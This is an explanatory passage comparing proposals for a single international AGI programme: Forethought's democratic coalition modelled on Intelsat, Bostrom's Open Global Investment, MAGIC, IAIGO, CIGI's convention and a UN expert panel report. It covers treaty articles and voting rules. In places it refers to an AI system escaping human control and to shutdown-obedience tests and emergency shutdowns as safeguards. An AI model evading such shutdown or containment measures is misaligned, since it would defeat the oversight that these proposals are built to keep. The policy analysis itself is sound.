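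When some developers are less careful than others, stopping the least careful one can remove most of the risk. Suppose four careful developers have a risk of 1 per cent each and a reckless one has a risk of 20 per cent. The average is still about 5 per cent and the total is still 23 per cent, but stopping the reckless developer would reduce the total to 4 per cent without any merger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If the reckless developer merged with the others, the joint programme might have a risk of 1 per cent with the careful staff setting its standards, or 20 per cent without them doing so.

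A single programme would also have no rivals to catch its mistakes. If rivals currently catch half of one another's fatal mistakes, a developer without rivals would have a risk of 10 per cent instead of 5, still well below the 23 per cent for five developers combined. But rivals might also help after something had gone wrong, such as by using their own AI to contain a system that had escaped control. If they managed this four times out of five, each developer's risk of an uncontained catastrophe would fall to 1 per cent and the combined risk to 4.9 per cent, about the same as the 5 per cent originally assumed for a single developer.

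If a single programme's staff missed an error, it might be in every copy of the world's only advanced AI, and nobody outside the programme would have a comparable system to respond with. The programme could set up separate teams to attack each other's work. That would provide some of the variety that several programmes would have, but the teams would still answer to the same managers and probably use many of the same methods.

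Nobody has measured these probabilities. The example mainly shows that a merger helps most if developers make different mistakes and can't contain one another's accidents.

### Guarding the weights and sharing control

A single programme would have fewer systems to protect and probably more money to protect them. Forethought is unsure that this would make theft less likely, because the programme might have just as many components to secure and a government could give several projects the same protection. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* says that China would find a merged Western project's model weights harder to steal, but might also make more effort to steal them.

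International staffing makes security harder. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, asks how a "CERN for AGI" could prevent espionage with employees from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. CERN does not have this problem because fundamental physics does not need as much secrecy. The problem would be most severe in a programme open to all UN members.

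Whether a single programme would prevent one country from dominating the others depends on its design, because the country hosting the data centres could seize them. Britain took part in the American atomic bomb project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation should continue after the war. Congress ended that cooperation by law in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes safeguards against a similar outcome. All the founding members would have switches to shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that the host could not use the weights without the consent of most of the others.

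### Forethought's comparison with the alternatives

By AGI, Forethought means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than human experts. The international project it has in mind is not open to all states on equal terms. A coalition of democracies that includes the United States would run it, and other countries could join later. The proposal weighs this project against three alternatives:

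| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition's project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the United States alone | It limits the power of any one country and has more legitimacy. It is more likely to share benefits formally. Pooled resources might give it a larger lead and more time to pause. | Bureaucracy could make it fall behind or handle dangerous AI incompetently. More participants could make secrets harder to keep. |
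| Competing companies under regulation | A monopoly is more likely, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with AI that pursues the wrong goals. Governments could improve security. | It concentrates power, which somebody could abuse, and it may reduce innovation. |
| A project led by the UN | It is more feasible, makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and is less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. | It has less legitimacy and is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict. |

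The deadlock in the last row would threaten only a programme that answered to the Security Council, which a UN-based programme need not do.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) tentatively concludes that the coalition's project is the most desirable option that states could realistically adopt. Its main concerns are that such an arrangement would be very unusual, that an international bureaucracy might make worse decisions than well-regulated companies, and that the project would concentrate power. The series describes itself as unfinished research that Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue.

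Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI for at least a short time. AI might start improving itself very quickly, and a developer with no close rival could then slow down. Even the option of pausing for a few months could be very valuable. The developer could also bring forward uses with less commercial or military value, ban particularly dangerous ones and protect the model weights more easily. To get far enough ahead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI closer, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control when it arrives. People who support a single programme mainly to slow AI down may well reject that trade-off.

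The monopoly might not need to cover every kind of advanced AI. Another note in Forethought's series argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while encouraging AI that helps with forecasting or ethical deliberation. The note leaves open whether developers could separate these capabilities in practice.

Forethought prefers democracies partly because it expects them to leave more room for moral reflection, compromise and trade than authoritarian governments would. It also considers a coalition of democracies less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy acting alone, because each member would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random. This case for a coalition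 is weaker for the proposal itself, which gives the United States a narrow majority of the votes and so lets it decide most questions alone.

### The danger of one powerful programme

The main reason to keep several projects is that a single one could concentrate power. Forethought found the overall effect of merging the Western projects very unclear, but guessed that it would be bad because it would make extreme concentrations of power more likely. The merged project would have no Western competitor, and the rest of the world might get less access to advanced AI. *AI centralization and the One Ring* argues that having several projects could greatly reduce this danger. If there is only one, designing the institution that governs it might be the most important constitutional problem in history.

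Defenders reply that power may concentrate anyway. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI pulls so far ahead that it becomes a world government in practice. Rivals would then have checked its power only temporarily. Forethought therefore wants a democratic coalition to build AGI under explicitly provisional rules, with major benefits and credible assurances of sovereignty for countries outside it.

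This reply is persuasive only if one project would leave the others far behind. If several developers stayed close together, each could limit what the others did, even if their internal rules failed. A sole programme's constitution would have to work the first time, because there would be no competitor to limit the programme if its leaders ignored the constitution. Joint ownership makes the constitution somewhat more likely to work, because each member has a reason to watch the others, but voting rights don't protect members if the people in charge of the AI can ignore the vote.

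### What if nobody can build superintelligence safely?

A merger does little good if the problem lies in the technology itself. If the risk in the example above were 90 per cent instead of 5 per cent, five independent developers would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, but a single programme would still have a 90 per cent chance of causing one. Better governance could not make up for methods that don't work. This is why some people, including Scher and colleagues, would rather ban superintelligence than transfer the work to an international institution.

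Defenders can answer that a single programme need not build superintelligence. It could study safety, test less dangerous models and wait, which companies find hard to do when a competitor is close behind. The programme would then work much like a ban on superintelligence that still allowed research.

The programme's mandate matters a great deal. Under Forethought's plan, the project would eventually build superintelligence, and governments that had spent enormous sums on it might be impatient for results. A programme that had to prove its methods safe before continuing would address this concern better, provided its members accepted that it might never continue.

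### Keep the companies and widen their ownership

Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, has proposed Open Global Investment as an alternative to both national and treaty-based projects. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block products it considered unsafe. It would also promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom thinks the present situation already approximates his proposal, so no new institution would be needed to get started.

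In the fullest version, a single "AGI Corp" would have several classes of shares. Anyone could buy the basic class. Shares with more votes might be available only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. The company would spread its data centres over several countries to make them harder to seize.

Bostrom expects property rights to be more reliable than a new governance scheme, because courts and companies have long experience with them. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have personal reasons to oppose nationalisation. Foreign investors would gain from the company's success, so they would have somewhat less reason to race against it.

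Share ownership is extremely unequal, but Bostrom argues that an American state project would be more unequal still. He puts the Gini coefficient of worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, since it would exclude almost 96 per cent of the world's people. This argument counts against nationalisation but not against a UN programme, which Bostrom concedes could be more inclusive. He objects to a UN programme because powerful states and investors would have little reason to accept it, and because international organisations are often slow and might not keep up with companies.

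Open Global Investment could work with one company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which would be better. If AGI is much like other technologies, competition should bring faster progress and better value for customers. If it is unusually dangerous, the leading company may need to pause at a critical point, and it can't easily do so with a less careful rival close behind. In that case, the host government could license only one company and press other countries to ban competing projects, which would create a sole developer without international ownership by treaty.

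A CERN for AGI would be the sole developer only if every capable state agreed to shut down its own projects. Bostrom suggests that states willing to do that might be just as willing to leave the work to a company they could invest in.

Supporters of a treaty can reasonably reply that China might close its own projects for an institution it helps to govern, but not for an American company, however many shares it could buy. Bostrom accepts that the chance to invest is currently far from enough to make America's rivals give up. The host government could also stop the company from selling its best AI abroad, so foreign shareholders might receive dividends while their countries went without the technology. People too poor to buy shares would depend on a government or charity to invest for them.

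The two approaches are compatible. Shareholder ownership could begin now, and Bostrom expects it to work alongside later international rules on standards, monitoring and enforcement. A single treaty-based programme would require far more of the same companies, because it would have to take over their most advanced work or pay them to do it under international control.

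## What would the treaty contain?

No published design is a complete treaty for a single programme. The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, but the proposal doesn't specify who would govern it. The proposal for an International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO) includes detailed voting rules but would let companies continue developing AGI with permission. CIGI's framework convention would license companies to build moderately risky AI and reserve riskier AI for a joint laboratory. A report to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly mainly recommends that the UN consider its options. None of the four explains how an international programme would take over companies' existing models, machines and staff.

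### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues want to control advanced AI before anyone trains it. They argue that inspecting a finished model comes too late because a system can improve rapidly during training. They conclude that one institution should do all advanced AI development, under constant oversight and with the means to abort a training run. This institution would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective.

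Exclusivity means member states would ban all training runs outside MAGIC above a set amount of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs. They would also refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. The limit would fall as developers learned to do more with less compute. Hausenloy and colleagues expect narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, to continue as before. But the limit would apply to both narrow and general models, so a very large model for designing drugs would need an exemption.

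MAGIC would be slow by design because of its focus on safety. Its researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If they succeeded, they would gradually move on to more capable systems. If not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Companies now sell models far more capable than GPT-4, so a programme that kept this starting point would begin years behind them.

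Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs so far, and that the search for them could backfire. A method for getting the same ability out of a smaller model might also make the largest existing models much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member states.

For security, the facility would have no internet connection and would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Scientists would know only their own part of the work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre could limit innovation and mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though it would be harder to secure and control.

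The collective part is the least detailed. The United States, China and a few other countries could start the project if they credibly promised to let everyone else take part. Members would share the benefits equitably, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines and later including the income from general-purpose AI. The proposal does not specify a formula for the shares, a governing board, a voting rule or a budget.

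Joining MAGIC would not give a state access to its research. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many states as possible to accept the moratorium but only a few people to do the most advanced work. MAGIC would choose staff for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and take nationality into account as far as possible. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. After leaving, they could not work on similar AI projects. The moratorium would already make most such projects illegal in member countries, so this restriction would matter mainly in non-member countries, where MAGIC would struggle to enforce it.

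Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside the political feasibility of a moratorium and the laws needed to enforce it. They imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries would first impose national moratoria, which a treaty could later build on and extend. This order is sensible, but it omits the hardest step, which is getting those first countries to halt.

### IAIGO

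*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty body under UN auspices. Christoph wrote the report for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI and other powerful technologies. The report has far more institutional detail than the MAGIC paper, although its "model treaty text" is a prose outline, not a set of articles.

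States, companies and civil society groups would vote in a General Assembly, which would set IAIGO's strategy, approve its budget and elect the Executive Council. The Executive Council would run the organisation and enforce its rules. Its members would come from the leading AI countries, companies and other regions. A Scientific Advisory Board would approve AGI research proposals. An Ethics and Equity Commission would write ethical guidelines, draft plans for distributing benefits and study whether AGI systems deserve moral consideration.

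In the Assembly, each state with advanced AI would have 100 votes, plus more for its technological contributions. States in a middle group would have 50 each, plus more for population, and the remaining states would have 25 each. Companies and civil society would share 200. If the United States and China were in the top group and the other 191 UN members in the bottom one, they would have 200 basic votes between them and the rest 4,775. Control of the Assembly would therefore depend on the extra votes, for which Christoph gives no formula.

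Critical decisions would need two thirds of the votes. Christoph also says that no member or coalition may exercise more than 40 per cent of the voting power, but any two-thirds majority would be a coalition that exceeds this cap. The cap presumably applies to permanent blocs, but a bloc with 40 per cent could still stop any critical decision. The Executive Council's rules are also unclear, because the report describes its normal procedure as a qualified majority in one place and as consensus in another.

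IAIGO would license large computing facilities, keep a global register of AI hardware and inspect laboratories. It could suspend a violator's access to compute, restrict its trade in AI hardware and impose fines. In an emergency, the Council's chair and two deputies could order the shutdown of a dangerous AGI system or restrict compute worldwide, and the full Council would review the order within 48 hours. A tribunal of nine judges would hear final appeals. IAIGO would rely on the Security Council to act against states that refused to comply, but the United States or China could veto any measure against itself there.

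IAIGO would mostly regulate AI and coordinate research. Its moratorium would cover only "unauthorised" AGI development, so approved companies could develop AGI and sell versions that IAIGO had certified as safe. IAIGO would also run a joint research programme that pooled money, computing and expertise from states, companies and universities, but it would have no exclusive right to develop AGI. IAIGO would become a single programme only if it refused to authorise anyone else, and the proposal does not require this.

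The scope of the moratorium is also uncertain. Christoph sets one threshold at 1,000 petaflop-days of training, which is about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of MAGIC's limit. OpenAI used more than three times as much to train GPT-3 in 2020. In an appendix, crossing the threshold triggers reporting and monitoring, which would be burdensome but workable. The introduction, however, lists it among the thresholds that "define AGI development". Under that reading, developers would need IAIGO's permission to train models that the leading companies surpassed years ago.

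To be certified, an AGI system would have to obey every shutdown command in testing and behave safely under 99 per cent of adversarial inputs, meaning inputs designed to make it misbehave. A system that only just met the second requirement would still fail on one in a hundred of these inputs, and attackers can easily try thousands.

States would pay 70 per cent of the running costs, in shares based on their GDP and AI capacity, and private partners and an endowment would cover the rest. Leading AI states and technology companies would contribute equally to a fund for research and monitoring technology, and another fund would help developing countries. The report gives no total. To prevent companies from gaining too much influence over their regulator, it proposes rotating the oversight staff, strict conflict-of-interest rules and an independent watchdog.

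IAIGO would take five to seven years to set up. States would negotiate the treaty in the first two years, then build the organisation and test it in pilot projects. Rigorous enforcement of the moratorium would begin only in the fifth year, so companies would have about four years to finish whatever they expected IAIGO to forbid. A complete treaty would need an interim halt or at least a freeze on the largest training runs.

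### The framework convention and its joint laboratory

CIGI's convention, whose lead authors are Duncan Cass-Beggs and Stephen Clare, would start with commitments that most states could accept quickly. It aims for "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity and has three objectives: to realise and share the benefits of AI, to reduce global risks, and to make decisions about AI's future through a legitimate process. The convention itself would create little more than a conference of the member states. Up to nine protocols would add specific duties: three on benefits, four on risks and two on decision-making.

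CIGI wants states to negotiate the safety protocol early. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by the danger they pose to the world:

- Negligible risk: no common international rules.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities can issue under common standards.
- Tolerable risk: only the joint laboratory may develop or run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until safety methods improve.

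Five institutions would operate these tiers. A scientific commission would assess the risk of each type of AI, using tests of its abilities and indirect measures such as compute. A council would make the political decisions, including how much risk to accept. An agency would write the licensing standards, accredit national authorities and monitor whether states comply. The joint laboratory could train a system above the licensing limit if the agency recommended it, the council authorised it and the potential benefits to the world justified the risk. An adjudicator would settle disputes and recommend penalties to the council.

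This design would adjust to events better than a fixed limit on compute. If safety research went well, few systems would need the laboratory and companies could do most of the work. If AI became more powerful but nobody could control it, the laboratory would take over the leading work but would not train the most powerful models possible.

Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI system with anything like the precision that nuclear regulators expect. CIGI notes that they typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to be below one in 10,000 per year. Where scientists disagree, CIGI would base decisions on the most cautious reasonable estimates. Experts disagree so much about AI that this rule might confine many of today's leading models to the laboratory or ban them outright.

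Splitting the subject into protocols also makes it harder to offer benefits in return for restraint. A country without advanced AI could accept the protocols on benefits and reject the one on safety, while the leading AI countries could do the opposite. A treaty that offers benefits in return for accepting a moratorium would have to link the protocols, for example by giving a share of the benefits only to countries that accept the safety protocol. CIGI expects a core group to adopt the safety protocol first and wants it to apply universally eventually, but does not say who would sit on the council or how the council would vote.

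### What the Council of Presidents report asks for

The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly consists of former presidents of the Assembly. It is not a governing body and does not speak for the UN. *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on the blog dw2 (2025), dates the Council to 1992. The Council convened a panel on AGI under Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation. The panel's nine members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and they took part in a personal capacity, according to the Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.

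The panel published its report in May 2025 and submitted it to the president of the General Assembly, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Some news outlets, including NDTV in *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action*, then presented it as a warning from the UN itself.

The report, UNCPGA (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. It asks for a special session of the General Assembly to discuss four things, which Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, lists:

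- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give member states early warnings
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI
- a UN framework convention on AGI, with shared objectives and flexible protocols, to manage the risks and distribute the benefits fairly
- a feasibility study on a UN agency for AGI

None of these would ban development or create a joint laboratory. A certification system suggests that several developers would continue to build AGI, and a feasibility study is not a decision to set up an agency. In a passage quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements*, the panel warns that AGI controlled by a few countries, companies or elite groups could create global monopolies over intelligence and industrial production. An institution open to all states might reduce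 that danger, but the panel doesn't propose one.

A year later there had been little progress. In May 2026 Glenn still listed a request for the special session as a matter for discussion, along with a draft resolution for willing states to organise the feasibility study. Glenn also reported Bengio's regret that the UN's scientific panel had no working group on AGI, and that most of its members worried more about current harms, inequality and human rights. The panel's brief that September did address AI escaping human control. Another member of Glenn's group, the lawyer José Villalobos, was leading work on a draft UN treaty at the Future of Life Institute.

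### The four designs compared

| | MAGIC | IAIGO | CIGI's convention | Council of Presidents report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the UN | None specified | Treaty body under UN auspices | Left open; UN talks are one possible route | General Assembly session and UN convention |
| Exclusive right to develop | Yes, above a compute limit | No; others need authorisation | Yes, for AI too risky to license but not banned | None |
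| Membership | Open to all states after a smaller group starts it | All states; companies and civil society also vote | All states; a core group may adopt the safety protocol first | Left to the convention |
| Decision rule | None given | Weighted votes, with two thirds for critical decisions | A council decides, but its voting rule is missing | None given |
| Benefit clause | Equitable sharing among members | Technology transfer and a fund for developing countries | Three separate protocols | Fair global distribution as an aim of the convention |
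| Enforcement | National bans and export controls | Inspections, fines, loss of compute and trade restrictions | Monitoring by the agency and sanctions by the council | Certification, without stated penalties |

MAGIC is the only one of the four that is a single programme from the start. CIGI's laboratory could become a single programme if scientists judged most advanced AI too dangerous for companies. IAIGO has the most developed institutions, and a treaty could borrow them but leave out the provision that lets companies develop AGI. Forethought's plan for a coalition of democracies, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, is more precise about voting.

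### The articles of a complete treaty

Drafts of a pure ban contain some of the legal language that the four designs lack. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles for the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues. Article I, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. Parties must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban against countries outside the agreement, but they need not enforce it themselves.

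The drafters included that clause because of the scale of the danger they see. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a single superintelligence built by an outsider to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A UN-based treaty would have to say whether "reasonable measures" include force. The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

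The table lists the subjects that a complete treaty would need to cover.

| Subject | Best starting point | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and principles | CIGI's objectives, with restrictions in proportion to the risk | Little |
| Definitions | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which defines AI, compute and advanced hardware | A definition of AGI precise enough for a court |
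| Moratorium | MIRI's Article I, with an exception for the programme | Wording for advanced AI short of superintelligence |
| The programme's mandate | The rule from Hausenloy and colleagues that work stops unless it is provably safe | What counts as proof, and who judges it |
| Institutions and voting | Christoph's four bodies | A formula for the extra votes |
| AI outside the programme | CIGI's licences and risk tiers | A reliable way to measure risk |
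| Staff and security | The vetting and secrecy rules from Hausenloy and colleagues | An agreement with the host country |
| Verification | Christoph's hardware register and inspections | Access to military sites |
| Benefits | CIGI's three protocols | Each state's share, and the conditions for receiving it |
| Breaches and disputes | Christoph's graded penalties and tribunal | A penalty that works against a great power |
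| Budget | Christoph's three funds | The amounts |
| Countries outside | MIRI's duty not to impede enforcement; export controls from Hausenloy and colleagues | Which measures are lawful |
| Changes to the treaty | Christoph's periodic reviews | Whether a majority can lower the compute limit for everyone |
| Entry into force and withdrawal | Christoph's call for early ratification by major AI powers | Which states must ratify, and what a state may take with it when it leaves |
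| Transfer of companies' work | None of the four designs | Almost everything |
| Military use | A protocol that CIGI names but does not draft | Whether the moratorium binds armed forces |

States could fill some of these gaps, such as the budget, through ordinary bargaining. The last two are more serious because they affect whether the programme could start.

### Taking over the companies' work

A moratorium can make companies stop, but it doesn't give the programme any models. MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, so either a company would have to hand over its weights or the programme would have to train comparable models from scratch. Handing over weights is easy, but the company would keep a working copy unless the treaty also required it to delete that copy, and inspectors could hardly be certain that it had deleted every backup.

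The treaty must also set rules for models already on sale. MAGIC's limit applies to training, so on its wording companies could keep selling any model they had finished before the treaty took effect. CIGI's third tier covers use as well as development. If the scientific commission raised its estimate of a model's risk, a company might have to withdraw a product it had sold under licence for years, and customers might depend on it by then. CIGI proposes no notice period and no arrangement for those customers.

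Data centres are harder to transfer than weights, and companies also need them to run existing models for customers, a use the treaty might still allow. The programme could lease part of a data centre, but sharing a site with commercial customers would make it hard to achieve the isolation that MAGIC requires. It could buy whole sites, but that could leave companies short of computing power for permitted uses. It could also build its own, which would probably delay the start by years.

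A treaty cannot transfer the staff. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that the world's best computing resources, good funding and MAGIC's reputation would attract them. Some researchers might well prefer a careful international project to a commercial race. But many own shares in their employers and would lose money if the moratorium succeeded, and MAGIC's supervision of their private lives would put others off. The threat of prison also raises a legal problem, because international organisations cannot imprison people and their staff usually have some immunity in the host country. The host would therefore have to make leaks a crime, and the programme would have to waive the immunity of anyone it wanted prosecuted.

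Companies would also demand compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and many investment treaties protect foreign owners similarly. Governments can often forbid a dangerous activity without paying for lost profits, although a court may treat a very severe restriction as a taking. A ban on large training runs would therefore cost less than seizing weights or data centres, which gives drafters a reason to let the programme train its own models.

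The US Congress set a small precedent in 1946 when it revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making their nuclear fuel, and promised the owners just compensation. But the government already owned most of the American atomic industry, so Congress did not have to buy out large private companies competing to build the technology.

The compensation owed to shareholders would depend heavily on the valuation date. Before the treaty, the share price of an AI company reflects hopes of enormous profits from AGI. Once investors expect a moratorium, much of that value disappears. Investment treaties commonly use the market value just before the expropriation became known. Under that rule, states would pay shareholders for profits that the treaty rules out as too dangerous to pursue. A later date would reduce the payment, but would give every investor a reason to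 oppose the treaty from the start.

The drafters would then have to decide who pays the compensation. If each government compensated its own companies, the United States would bear most of the cost of a programme that benefits everyone. If the programme paid from its common budget, poor countries would help buy out American shareholders. Christoph largely avoids the question by letting companies keep selling certified AGI, but the programme would then lose its exclusive right to develop it. One compromise would be to compensate companies partly with licences to sell what the programme invents. This would save public money, but it would also give the companies a reason to press the programme for marketable products when it ought to slow down.

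### Military use

If a moratorium exempted armed forces, governments could continue the race in secret. Including them would mean asking military powers to open some of their most sensitive computing to foreign inspectors. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss the choice, and CIGI leaves military risks to a later protocol. Christoph would give major powers exclusive access to certified AGI for defence, with safeguards to stop it from making lethal decisions on its own. This might persuade them to join, but a programme meant to benefit everyone would then be supplying its strongest members' armed forces.

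Nuclear treaties provide precedents for both a strict ban on military use and a loophole. The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency forbids states to use the agency's help for any military purpose, and the AI treaty could say the same about the programme's models. This would be hard to enforce because an army can use a general-purpose model for planning or logistics as easily as a hospital can. The loophole is in the standard inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than weapons, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption for AI would be much more dangerous, because a military data centre that trained a permitted model could use the same chips to train a forbidden one.

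## Who would control the programme?

Supporters want the treaty to prevent any one company or country from monopolising advanced AI, but it would do this by giving the programme a monopoly. A state that disliked the programme's decisions could not turn to another developer. The safeguards would therefore have to lie in how states vote, where they keep the machines and model weights, and what they forbid the staff and the models to do. Forethought has worked out a fairly detailed voting scheme modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

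### Four ways to count votes

If each state has one vote, as in the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's, and states with less than a tenth of the world's people can form a two-thirds majority. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank instead weight votes largely by financial contribution. Under a double majority, a decision needs both enough members and enough weighted votes. A veto lets a named state block a decision alone, as the five permanent members of the Security Council can.

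Suppose that members A, B, C, D and E pay 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the programme's costs and hold the same shares of the votes. A simple majority is more than half of the votes.

| Rule | Smallest groups that can pass a decision | Smallest groups that can block one |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, simple majority | Any three members | Any three members |
| Weighted votes, simple majority | A and any one other | A alone; B, C, D and E together |
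| Weighted votes, two-thirds majority | A and B; A, C and D; A, C and E | A alone; B and C; B, D and E |
| Double majority: more than half of the weighted votes and of the members | A and any two others | A alone; any three others |
| One vote each, simple majority, with vetoes for A and B | A, B and any one other | A alone; B alone; C, D and E together |

Under the weighted rules, A has 50 votes and the other four have 50 between them. Every decision needs either more than half the votes or two thirds, so A can block any decision but can't pass one alone. With one more vote, A could pass every ordinary decision by itself.

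A member's percentage is a poor guide to its power. Under a simple majority, B's 20 votes give it no more power than E's 5, because either member can give A a majority, but no decision can pass without A. Under a two-thirds majority, 11 combinations of members can pass a decision, and all of them include A. B's vote is essential in five of them, C's in three, and D's and E's in one each, although D pays twice as much as E.

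Control also depends on whether members vote to start a training run or to stop one. If each large run needs a two-thirds vote to begin, A can block it alone, and B and C can block it together. If a run continues until two thirds vote to stop it, A can keep it going even if everyone else objects. A cautious treaty would therefore require a large majority to start or resume a run and a much smaller one to halt it.

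*Voting Rules in International Organizations*, by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, finds that all the major voting systems are unsatisfactory, mainly because it is hard to design a rule that permits efficient decisions and still protects each member's legitimate interests. Posner and Sykes think quadratic voting could solve this in theory. Each member would buy votes at a total price proportional to the square of the number bought, so ten votes would cost a hundred times as much as one. Members would then spend most on the questions they cared about most. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new or unusual to put into practice. It would also be risky to try in a programme with one very rich member.

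### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan is based on the idea that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions. The United States would run the project from day to day, which should make the project easier for Washington to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy.

Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because the semiconductor industry depends on them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization. China would not be a founder either, because Forethought assumes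 the United States would not agree to include it. Forethought admits that this group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI.

The members' votes would follow their equity, or ownership shares:

- The United States would have 52 per cent.
- The other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them.
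- Countries "in good standing" would receive 10 per cent, half divided equally and half by population.
- Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as the project needed money for successive training runs.

Only countries could vote, and only those with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. The equally divided shares would give each country less than 0.03 per cent, so a poor country would have no realistic prospect of a seat. Intelsat let small investors combine their shares to qualify for a joint seat, but Forethought's plan has no such provision.

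Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The draft treaty counts the following as major:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the document that sets out how a model should behave
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
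- whether to transfer intellectual property to a company
- whether to reject a willing new member
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty, and its enforcement

A two-thirds majority would also have to approve the project's safety policy. The list omits the budget, the size of training runs and the choice of senior staff, so the United States could apparently decide these alone.

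The two-thirds rule may restrain the United States less than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, those shares would carry no votes, and America would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over two thirds. If the shares reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes either, America would have 78 per cent. The rule would constrain the United States only if countries bought enough of the 23 per cent, or if the treaty counted two thirds of all shares, voting or not. Otherwise, the only real limit on American power would be the requirement that six founders agree. Forethought's summary includes that requirement, but the draft treaty requires only two thirds of the votes.

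Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they verifiably refrained from training models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without its permission and did not attack its members. Countries in good standing could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people within its borders. Countries that lost their good standing would lose access to AI-related trade.

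The draft is a few pages of plain English. Its purpose clause calls for AGI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". A model is "safe" if its developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and if it can't help anyone carry out a catastrophic plan. It is "secure" if even a state's hackers can't steal it. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system counted as AGI. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept oversight to show that the models could not substantially automate AI research. The project could change this limit, which is a thousand times MAGIC's.

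Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says in a footnote that its author has become more hesitant since writing the plan. He now thinks that AI may improve itself less dramatically than he had expected, and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for any international project.

### What happened at Intelsat

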